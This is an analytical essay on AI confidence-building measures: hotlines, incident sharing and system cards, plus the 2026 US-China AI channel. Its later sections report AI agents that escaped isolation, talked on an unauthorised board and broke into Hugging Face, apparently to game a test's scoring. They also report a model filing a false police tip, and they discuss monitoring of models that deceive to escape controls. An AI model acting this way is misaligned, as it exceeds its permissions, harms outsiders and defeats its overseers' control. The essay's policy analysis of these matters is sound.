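# The 2023 workshop proceedings "Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence"

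## Confidence-building measures and the case for applying them to AI

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that rival states take to make their conduct more predictable to one another, so that a misunderstanding does not lead to hostilities. A government might announce a missile test a day ahead, invite foreign officers to watch an exercise, or keep a line open to the other side's defence ministry. Unlike arms control, these steps do not remove weapons or cap what states may deploy. The arms control treaty New START, the last to limit American and Russian strategic forces, set maximum numbers of deployed warheads and launchers. The two categories overlap, since New START also contained reporting and risk-reduction duties, as RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) points out, and such duties can stand alone as CBMs. Domestic AI regulation differs from both because it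 governs what companies owe their customers, whereas a CBM concerns what one state can know about another.

The best-known early confidence-building measure came out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the "hotline", which at first carried only teletype messages. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, after years in which their warships and aircraft had shadowed, buzzed and sometimes collided with each other. Each navy agreed to keep clear of the other's formations, signal its manoeuvres and avoid mock attacks, and officers from both sides met every year to review complaints.

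Confidence-building measures in Europe began modestly. The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in 1975, called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Giving notice and inviting observers were both voluntary. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and doubled the notice period. Most importantly, it gave every participant the right to inspect suspicious military activity on site, and the host could not refuse. The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data on forces and budgets and a procedure for demanding an explanation of unusual military activity.

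### The workshop and its six measures

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, August 2023) proposes applying such measures to foundation models, which are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. It uses the term loosely, to refer to large language models and generative AI as well. The document is the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, led by Sarah Shoker, and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, founded by Andrew Reddie. People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society heard presentations, then split into breakout groups to design possible measures.

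The paper has twenty-three named authors, and some other participants chose to stay anonymous. The listed affiliations include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, as well as Western think tanks and research centres. They include no Chinese institution, which is a real gap because the paper's main example of a hotline failing is the Chinese military's refusal to take an American call during the 2023 balloon crisis. The authors state that they do not speak for their employers, so the text is not a commitment by OpenAI or Anthropic. The workshop did not test anything. Shoker and colleagues record what informed people proposed and what worried them, and they warn that their measures are neither exhaustive nor equally feasible.

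They sort the measures with four categories from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

| Measure | What it involves | UN category |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | A communication link, ready in advance, through which rivals can reach the right counterpart quickly | Communication and coordination |
| Incident sharing | Reporting failures, misuse and near misses to other parties | Communication and coordination |
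| Model, transparency and system cards | Documents in which a developer states a system's intended uses, limits and test results | Transparency |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Information attached to a piece of media about its origin and edits, or a detectable signal inside generated content | Observation and verification |
| Collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises | Probing a model together as an adversary would, and talking through responses to an imagined crisis | Cooperation and integration |
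| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Exchanging test data and repeatable tests of capability or safety | Cooperation and integration |

"Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges that its categories overlap, and provenance could equally be classed under transparency. It leaves out cyber operations on the ground that years of work on norms in that field deserved a separate forum.

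By 2023, Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Paul Scharre had been writing about CBMs for AI for three years, mostly with military systems in mind. Horowitz and Scharre, for instance, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" between governments, covering autonomous military craft in the air and at sea. The workshop focused on general-purpose models that private companies build and sell widely. Many of its six measures fall to AI companies, alone or together with governments, because a government cannot do things like watermark the output of a model it did not make.

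### Misperception as a cause of war

The argument for applying CBMs to AI has four premises: misperception has caused or widened wars; foundation models add new sources of misperception; CBMs suit a fast-moving technology better than treaties do; and rivals can share research on a model's safety without giving away research on its performance, because the two are largely separate.

Shoker and colleagues give misperception a prominent causal role in both world wars, in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and in the more recent wars in Iraq and Syria. This claim is too broad to help their case much. British and French leaders certainly misread Hitler in the 1930s, but they took him for less dangerous than he was, and more reassurance from Berlin would have deepened the mistake. CBMs are meant to correct the opposite error, seeing an attack where nobody plans one. The proceedings also cite James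 Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), which argues that states often lack information about each other because each has reasons to bluff. This raises a second difficulty, since a voluntary disclosure by such a state is not worth much unless someone can check it.

"Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence" also cites airliners that militaries shot down by mistake and the long list of nuclear false alarms. In September 1983, for example, Soviet early-warning equipment reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false. Such incidents support a narrower premise than the world wars do, that a false reading at a tense moment can kill people or come close to starting a war. That premise is enough to justify a hotline, so the case does not depend on the world wars.

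### What foundation models add

The proceedings describe two kinds of doubt that foundation models create in a crisis. The first is whether content is authentic. In March 2022, for example, a fake video on social media showed President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist whose work the proceedings draw on, has warned of deepfakes that can hold a conversation, and of sets of fakes released over weeks, in between real events, to build a believable false history.

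The other doubt is about who or what made a decision. Suppose a commander fires a missile after an AI system has summarised the intelligence and ranked the targets. The other side sees only the missile, so it cannot tell whether the cause was a deliberate order, an operator's misuse of the system or a malfunction, and those call for very different responses. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) added that owning such a model reveals little about what its owner means to do with it, because the same base model can serve unrelated purposes. This makes it easier for owners to lie about their intentions.

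In 2023, most of these risks were still predictions. Shoker and colleagues call the risks of foundation models "nascent or empirically unconfirmed" and argue instead from older technologies, and their most detailed example involves an airliner.

### Iran Air Flight 655

"Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence" lists overtrust in machines among the lessons of the USS Vincennes incident. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes carried Aegis, the most advanced radar and air-defence system then at sea. According to Shoker and colleagues, Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later identified it correctly, but the crew continued to rely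 on the first identification.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts this on the central point. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, had the ship's data tapes, and he concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed". The tapes showed the aircraft climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it, and sending only a civilian transponder code. The label "F-14", an Iranian fighter, came from a member of the crew. It happened roughly like this:

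1. The sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds.
2. The range gate, which fixed the distance at which his equipment picked up transponder replies, did not move with the aircraft. It stayed near the airfield.
3. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground probably answered.
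4. He read a military code, took it for the airliner's and announced an F-14.

Minutes later a second sailor began calling out that the aircraft was descending, when the figures at his own station must have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced he was watching an attack and distorted the data to fit that belief. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to distinguish types of aircraft. The crew therefore had no initial identification from the machine to overtrust. The captain trusted his team, and Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

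Even so, the equipment had flaws. An operator had to move the range gate by hand, which made mistakes easy, and the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Crowe asked for better displays, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would modify them. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical command, describes what may have been a worse fault. It says the computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he heard that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the jet. Fogarty had ruled out a track crossover on the data link between ships, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile. If Cox is right, the software was partly to blame.

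Overtrust did play a part, but mostly among people who were not aboard the Vincennes. Cox writes that the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged the aircraft to be an airliner, assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own, and kept his assessment to himself. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the task force commander also agreed to the engagement partly because he trusted Aegis. The Navy was investigating itself, however, and the account it first released left out that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters.

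The Vincennes case therefore supports the premise in a changed form. A crew and a system can together produce an error that appears nowhere in the system's data, and outsiders cannot see where it arose. Cox writes that thirty years after the event, Iranians still believe the Americans shot the airliner down on purpose, so the doubt about who or what decided has lasted. A language model that condenses radar and intelligence reports into a paragraph might make things worse by removing the one safeguard the Vincennes had, a correct number on a screen that somebody could have read. This is plausible, but the 1988 incident cannot prove it.

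The incident is better evidence for the remedy than for the diagnosis. Fogarty found that the American radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed, and Cox notes that the Vincennes's crew never tried the air traffic control frequencies. A similar challenge had already caused a near miss on 8 June 1988, when the USS Halyburton warned a British Airways flight on its way into Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and came close to hitting another civilian aircraft. Dubai's controllers protested, and the American embassy apologised. Fogarty recommended warnings that state the aircraft's code, position, altitude and course, and closer contact with air traffic controllers. His superior thought the task force's revised warning was already good enough. Such changes are ordinary confidence-building measures and would have required few resources.

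### Easily adopted, easily dropped

Shoker and colleagues favour confidence-building measures (CBMs) over a treaty because treaties are slow and apply to defined weapons. The UN forum on autonomous weapons, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), deals with things its members recognise as weapons, and a text generator is not obviously one, even if its output can worsen a crisis. Developers also keep finding new capabilities in models after training, so a detailed treaty could be out of date before it enters into force. A CBM needs only two willing parties, or even one. Governments that would hesitate to stake their credibility on a treaty can try a CBM, which can start small and be strengthened later.

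The path from Helsinki to Vienna is good evidence for that last point, but the move from voluntary notice to compulsory inspection took eleven years, which is a very long time in AI. It also came after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy on inspections, so the measures did not become stricter on their own.

An obvious objection to CBMs is that states can drop them as easily as they adopt them, and probably will at the worst moment. The workshop proceedings acknowledge that CBMs are more easily modified "(and discarded)". Shoker and colleagues wrote more bluntly in 2024 that CBMs have no legal reinforcement and that a state can revoke one in protest. They also thought that states would take part only if they understood the risks in the same way. In reply to the objection, they noted that Russia had continued to notify the United States of its missile launches throughout the invasion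 of Ukraine, under a data exchange that dates from the Cold War. A state that continues such notifications during a conflict gives some reassurance because it could have stopped.

The launch-notification example still seems to hold in 2026. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no legally binding curbs on deploying strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). On the same day, a Russian military analyst quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* urged both sides to keep the notifications going, so their survival was not certain. In August, 41 states called for at least 24 hours' warning of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. The Russian foreign ministry rejected the appeal but said that it did not concern Russia, which already notifies the United States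 on a reciprocal basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). RT is a state outlet and the claim is Moscow's own, so it deserves some caution.

Two things weaken the example even if the claim is true. First, the exchange covers little. Шульга recalled in the Radio Svoboda report *США, Україна та ще 39 країн закликали заздалегідь інформувати про пуски балістичних* that Russia has carried out tests without any notice, and named the nuclear-powered Burevestnik, which is a cruise missile, not a ballistic one. Second, the notices rest on an agreement that Washington and Moscow signed in 1988, so they are a poor stand-in for the looser, unsigned measures the workshop had in mind for AI.

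CBMs do get dropped, but binding treaties have fared no better in the US-Russian relationship. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, according to RUSI. CBMs can also be easier and quicker to restore. The US and Russian militaries suspended their high-level dialogue in 2021 and agreed to restore it on the day New START lapsed, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

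### Voluntary measures and binding law

Some governments also object that CBMs could take the place of a binding treaty. In the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, members of the Non-Aligned Movement have pressed for a legally binding instrument and refuse to accept voluntary measures as a substitute. A CBM makes a weapon's use more predictable without prohibiting the weapon, which suits the states that have it, and a government that opposes a ban can argue that its voluntary commitments make one unnecessary. The CCW works by consensus, so a few such governments can block a treaty. In 2023 its members could agree only to draft elements of "an instrument", and they left open whether it would be legally binding.

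Shoker and colleagues reply that CBMs do not subvert the UN's work and can accompany it. European states set a good precedent in November 1990, when they adopted the Vienna Document in the same week that NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed a binding treaty cutting their tanks and artillery. Neither agreement hindered the other. But the 2024 article is less reassuring, because its position is close to the substitution that the objecting states fear. In it, Shoker and colleagues present CBMs as a method for when treaties and bans have become politically difficult, and they count the campaign to ban autonomous weapons among the failures.

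The objection is strongest where states are negotiating a binding text, as with autonomous weapons. It is much weaker for fake videos or AI summaries of intelligence, which fall outside the CCW's remit, because states would not be giving up a treaty by adopting confidence-building measures there.

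## Crisis hotlines and incident sharing

Suppose a drone fires on a patrol boat in disputed waters, and the government that lost the boat has a few hours to decide whether it is under attack. A crisis hotline lets its officials ask the other side directly whether a commander gave the order or a system acted without one, and whether anyone intended the result. They can also state their red lines, the acts that would make them retaliate. Shoker and colleagues give the example of Russia's hacking of American election systems in 2016. That October, the Obama administration warned Moscow through a link the two countries had created three years earlier for cyber incidents.

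A hotline call cannot prove that the caller is telling the truth. A government that ordered a strike can blame the software, and AI makes this excuse more credible because malfunctions are believable and outsiders cannot inspect the system. The caller can also be sincere but wrong. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the Pentagon first announced that the ship had hit an F-14. If Washington had called Tehran at that point, it would have passed on the crew's mistake in good faith. A caller is more convincing when his government also does something the other side can observe, such as grounding its other drones.

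Shoker and colleagues also worry that, in a world with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis communication between the other two. They do not say how, but one obvious way would be to fake an official's voice convincingly.

### The unanswered call of February 2023

The proceedings include a counterexample to their proposal for crisis hotlines. In early February 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States, and an American fighter shot it down off the coast of South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would not take the call, even though the two defence ministries had had a direct line since 2008.

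Researchers disagreed about the reason for the silence. Some thought the PLA saw transparency and confidence-building measures (CBMs) as "disadvantageous" because they normalize "increasingly brazen behavior". On this view, a hotline makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to patrol close to China, so Beijing has no interest in making it work well. Another researcher thought Chinese officers were afraid of being blamed for bringing bad news to their superiors. China's defence ministry said at the time that the Americans had spoiled the atmosphere for a conversation by shooting the balloon down.

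Shoker and colleagues conclude that hotlines may work only if both sides share a view of the risks of foundation models and believe that CBMs reduce the danger of escalation. They hope that exercises, joint red teaming and incident sharing can supply the evidence for such a view. A shared view would help if the PLA objects to CBMs on principle. It would help much less if officers fear blame, since an officer can be convinced that AI is dangerous and still not answer the phone. Standing orders that say who answers, and that protect that officer for doing so, would probably help more. A shared view also won't stop a government from refusing a call as a protest.

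### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Three years later Washington and Beijing agreed to build something close to what the workshop had proposed. None of the published texts mentions the workshop, and hotlines are an old enough idea that the negotiators did not need it. As Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 without formalising it. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how this would work. Within a week, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ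 slightly:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the two governments mean roughly the same technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. Neither text defines "incident", which is a bigger problem. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that the public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

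It is also unclear how the channel relates to the military lines. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry announced a separate plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. Either channel could plausibly handle an accident with a military AI system. The AI talks began among trade officials. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first dialogue took place within the regular economic and trade consultations. It is useful that those officials meet often, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the talks on AI.

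Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the agreement is a CBM and not arms control. It does not restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance of power between them, and it has no enforcement or verification mechanism. This seems right, and it means that an alert through the channel has the same weakness as any hotline call, because the recipient would have to take the sender's word for what a model did.

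The agreement is a partial test of the workshop's condition, because the two governments share only some of their fears. Lonergan writes that both worry about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons, and in 2024 they agreed that humans must control the use of such weapons. But China also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule. Beijing might treat a chatbot that spread criticism of the Party as a security incident, but Washington would call it free speech. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi stresses human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that even as Trump agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

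They reached an agreement anyway, so rivals can create a channel without a common view of the risk. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides do not need strategic trust first, only an acknowledgement that both are vulnerable. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, was less optimistic and expected anything substantive to come only after trust had grown. However, Shoker and colleagues were writing about using a hotline, not creating one, and in 2023 the line already existed. Direct contact had also failed in 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The workshop's condition will remain untested in the new channel until one government sends the other an unwelcome alert.

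It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The leaders met on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for human control, but does not mention the channel. The same day, Trump spoke against global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

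On his return, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the Xinhua account includes nothing so specific. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the dialogue as planned for that month in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. If officials did meet, neither government appears to have published what they agreed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

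### Learning from failures

A hotline is for one crisis at a time, and its users need quick answers. Incident sharing works over months or years. Organisations report their failures and near misses, somebody compares the reports, and others change their equipment or training before the same thing happens to them. The US-China channel is nominally for incidents, but Bessent describes a way to send prompt warnings, which makes it closer to a hotline.

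Shoker and colleagues borrow the idea of incident sharing from industries such as aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the American government opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots can report their own errors. NASA runs it, so the reports do not go straight to the regulator, and NASA removes the names. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

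Workshop participants thought an AI incident-response body could work like the emergency response teams in computer security, usually called CERTs. These teams collect reports of attacks, help the victims and warn everyone else. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first one in 1988, after a self-spreading program disabled thousands of computers.

Public databases of AI incidents already existed in 2023, including the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They relied mainly on journalism, so they were good at recording public events, such as a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, but much less likely to capture a failure inside a company. Workshop participants suggested a comparable database for international security, focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour.

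For the military, the proceedings cite the "international autonomous incidents agreement" that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Horowitz and Scharre observe that a human officer can follow a vague instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." An autonomous craft follows its programming even when the situation has changed, so it can do something its commander never wanted without malfunctioning. Drones had already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. The agreement would reduce doubt about how far humans intended an autonomous craft's behaviour, much as the 1972 naval agreement did for crewed ships.

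The workshop faced a harder problem than Horowitz and Scharre did. Two navies both know when their craft nearly collide, but when a language model misbehaves on a company's servers, the company may be the only one that can know, and it may not have noticed. The workshop did not settle what counts as an incident, why anyone would report one, or how to make reports accurate without exposing trade secrets or users' private data.

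### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Researchers from both OpenAI and Hugging Face co-wrote the 2023 proceedings.

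The same month, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

Shoker and colleagues suggested separating dangerous new capabilities, such as designing a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. Neither category fits well here, because nobody misused the models, and what the agents did without permission was more worrying than any single skill. A definition based on the harm done would include the break-in but wrongly leave out the tip, which is the kind of near miss that aviation safety programmes collect. An agent that can file a false report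 with the police can presumably file one with a coastguard. The unauthorised message board would also have been worth reporting, even if the agents had attacked no one.

The incentives to report also differ. The victim of a break-in has its own records and reasons to speak up, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in quiet. In contrast, the police had dismissed the tip as spam and might never have learned where it came from. Anthropic reported the incident and was publicly rebuked, which a company could have avoided by saying nothing. Pilots get some protection in exchange for reporting, but AI companies have no similar protection from this kind of embarrassment.

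The incentives to share incidents are worse between states. Lim and Kok report that in September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. A Chinese official who disclosed a dangerous failure at one of those companies would be giving the accusers evidence. He might still disclose it if a warning would prevent retaliation against China for a third party's attack.

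On accuracy, Shoker and colleagues list methods that other industries use, including anonymised data, confidentiality agreements, security audits and trusted third parties. METR acted as a third party in the Hugging Face case, and OpenAI's account would have been less credible without it. The false tip raises a problem missing from the workshop's list. Even a willing company cannot report what it has not detected, and an accurate report two months later comes too late to help in a crisis.

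### The exclusion of cyber risk

Shoker and colleagues left out cyber operations because of existing work on norms. That work includes the Tallinn Manuals, in which legal experts set out how international law applies to such operations, as well as NATO's statements on what counts as cyber war and a UN expert group's norms for states. The omission was reasonable in 2023, when the paper already had six measures to cover, but it excluded the area where AI agents caused one of the most serious incidents of 2026.

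The existing norms also do not settle a case like the attack on Hugging Face, because they mostly concern what governments do or knowingly allow, and no government ordered that attack. If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, its defenders would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from an American company and had good reason to suspect the US government. A hotline could then do what the workshop wanted, provided that OpenAI had told the US government what was happening. Lim and Kok note that the US-China plan has no role for the private sector, which is a serious omission when companies hold most of the relevant information.

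### What the law requires

California and the European Union have made some previously voluntary incident reporting mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, sets deadlines for the first report.

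| Rules | Incident | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
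| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | Same | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or losing control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. It includes cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

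The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify as a cybersecurity breach under the EU code. It is doubtful that it would qualify in California, because the attack injured nobody and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is "designed" to make agents deceive the company running it. The false tip does not seem to qualify under either set of rules, and a small model like Haiku 4.5 may fall below California's computing threshold anyway.

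These laws give companies a reason to report, because California can fine a developer up to a million dollars per violation. They also give secrets some protection, since California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. But the deadlines run from the moment a company discovers an incident or learns of its model's part in it, so they would not have shortened the two months in which Anthropic missed the tip. Neither law requires anyone to inform a rival state. California may pass a report to the federal government, which can then decide whether to alert Beijing. Fifteen days is a sensible time for working out what went wrong, but a government that believes it is under attack will not wait that long.

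## System cards, content provenance and watermarks

A company publishes a system card along with the system, so a foreign government can read the card before any crisis, whereas incident reports are filed after something has gone wrong. The card describes the system's intended uses and limits and gives the results of attempts to make the system misbehave. The practice grew out of the short "model cards" that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019.

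A rival can learn from a system card how a system behaves without learning how to copy it. A foreign ministry could read that a model invents details when it summarises long reports, for example, but would not gain access to the model or its training method. This relies on the workshop's premise that safety research and performance research are largely separate. The premise is weaker in defence, where an enemy could use a list of a system's failures to defeat it. If a navy published the conditions under which its software misreads radar, its enemies would know which conditions to create. Defence cards would therefore probably have to be quite general.

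Shoker and colleagues wanted cards for defence systems to cover two further risks: operators relying too much on the machine, and errors in how the machine and its crew interact. Their example is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that explodes on its target. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to Libya's Tripoli government had used it against retreating troops. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that the drone had picked its own target on that occasion, or that it had killed anyone, though some newspapers reported the first killing by a robot that chose its own victim. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator has to select the target.

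In this dispute, a system card could have settled which functions the Kargu-2 can perform without an operator, but only a flight log would show how the operator used the drone that day. The Vincennes case suits the workshop's purpose better. If the captain of the USS Sides had read in plain words that Aegis could not tell aircraft types apart, he might have trusted his own judgement and spoken up.

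### Checking a card

The main objection in the proceedings is that outsiders cannot verify a system card. Developers often documented a version of the model that was never released to the public. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, for instance, reproduced alarming answers from an early version, but the released model had been trained to refuse such requests. States also have motives to mislead their rivals. A state might exaggerate its model's abilities in order to deter an attack, or understate them in order to hide an advantage. Rivals can test an exaggerated claim by asking for a demonstration. Understatement is harder to expose, because when a model fails a test, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it lacks the ability or its owner held it back.

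In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators tried some forms of checking, in a much friendlier setting than a rivalry between states. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes further than a system card because it draws a conclusion about danger from test results. The section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, contains eight main claims and runs to more than sixty pages. The workshop wanted cards that policymakers could read, but few will read a report this long to the end. Anthropic also lists ways in which it could be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, in which case even an honest account of the results would be misleading.

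The evaluator METR reviewed that part in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version and that made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government, which has only the public version, would therefore have got too favourable a picture even if every published sentence was true.

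Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the report alone, so they could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, with little means of checking whether the evidence was accurate.

### Assessors inside the companies

To close that gap, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators examine it and publish their conclusions. Under the new terms, Anthropic gave up its veto and can redact only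 narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Redaction can still remove important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

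Those conclusions were mixed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR is evidently willing to contradict Anthropic in public, which is a good reason to believe it. However, readers of the redacted assessment must take much of the reasoning on trust, and the Chinese government has little more reason to trust an American nonprofit than an American company.

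OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff have four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) noted that this seemed much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its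 work, so readers can tell whether it looked somewhere and found nothing or was not allowed to look.

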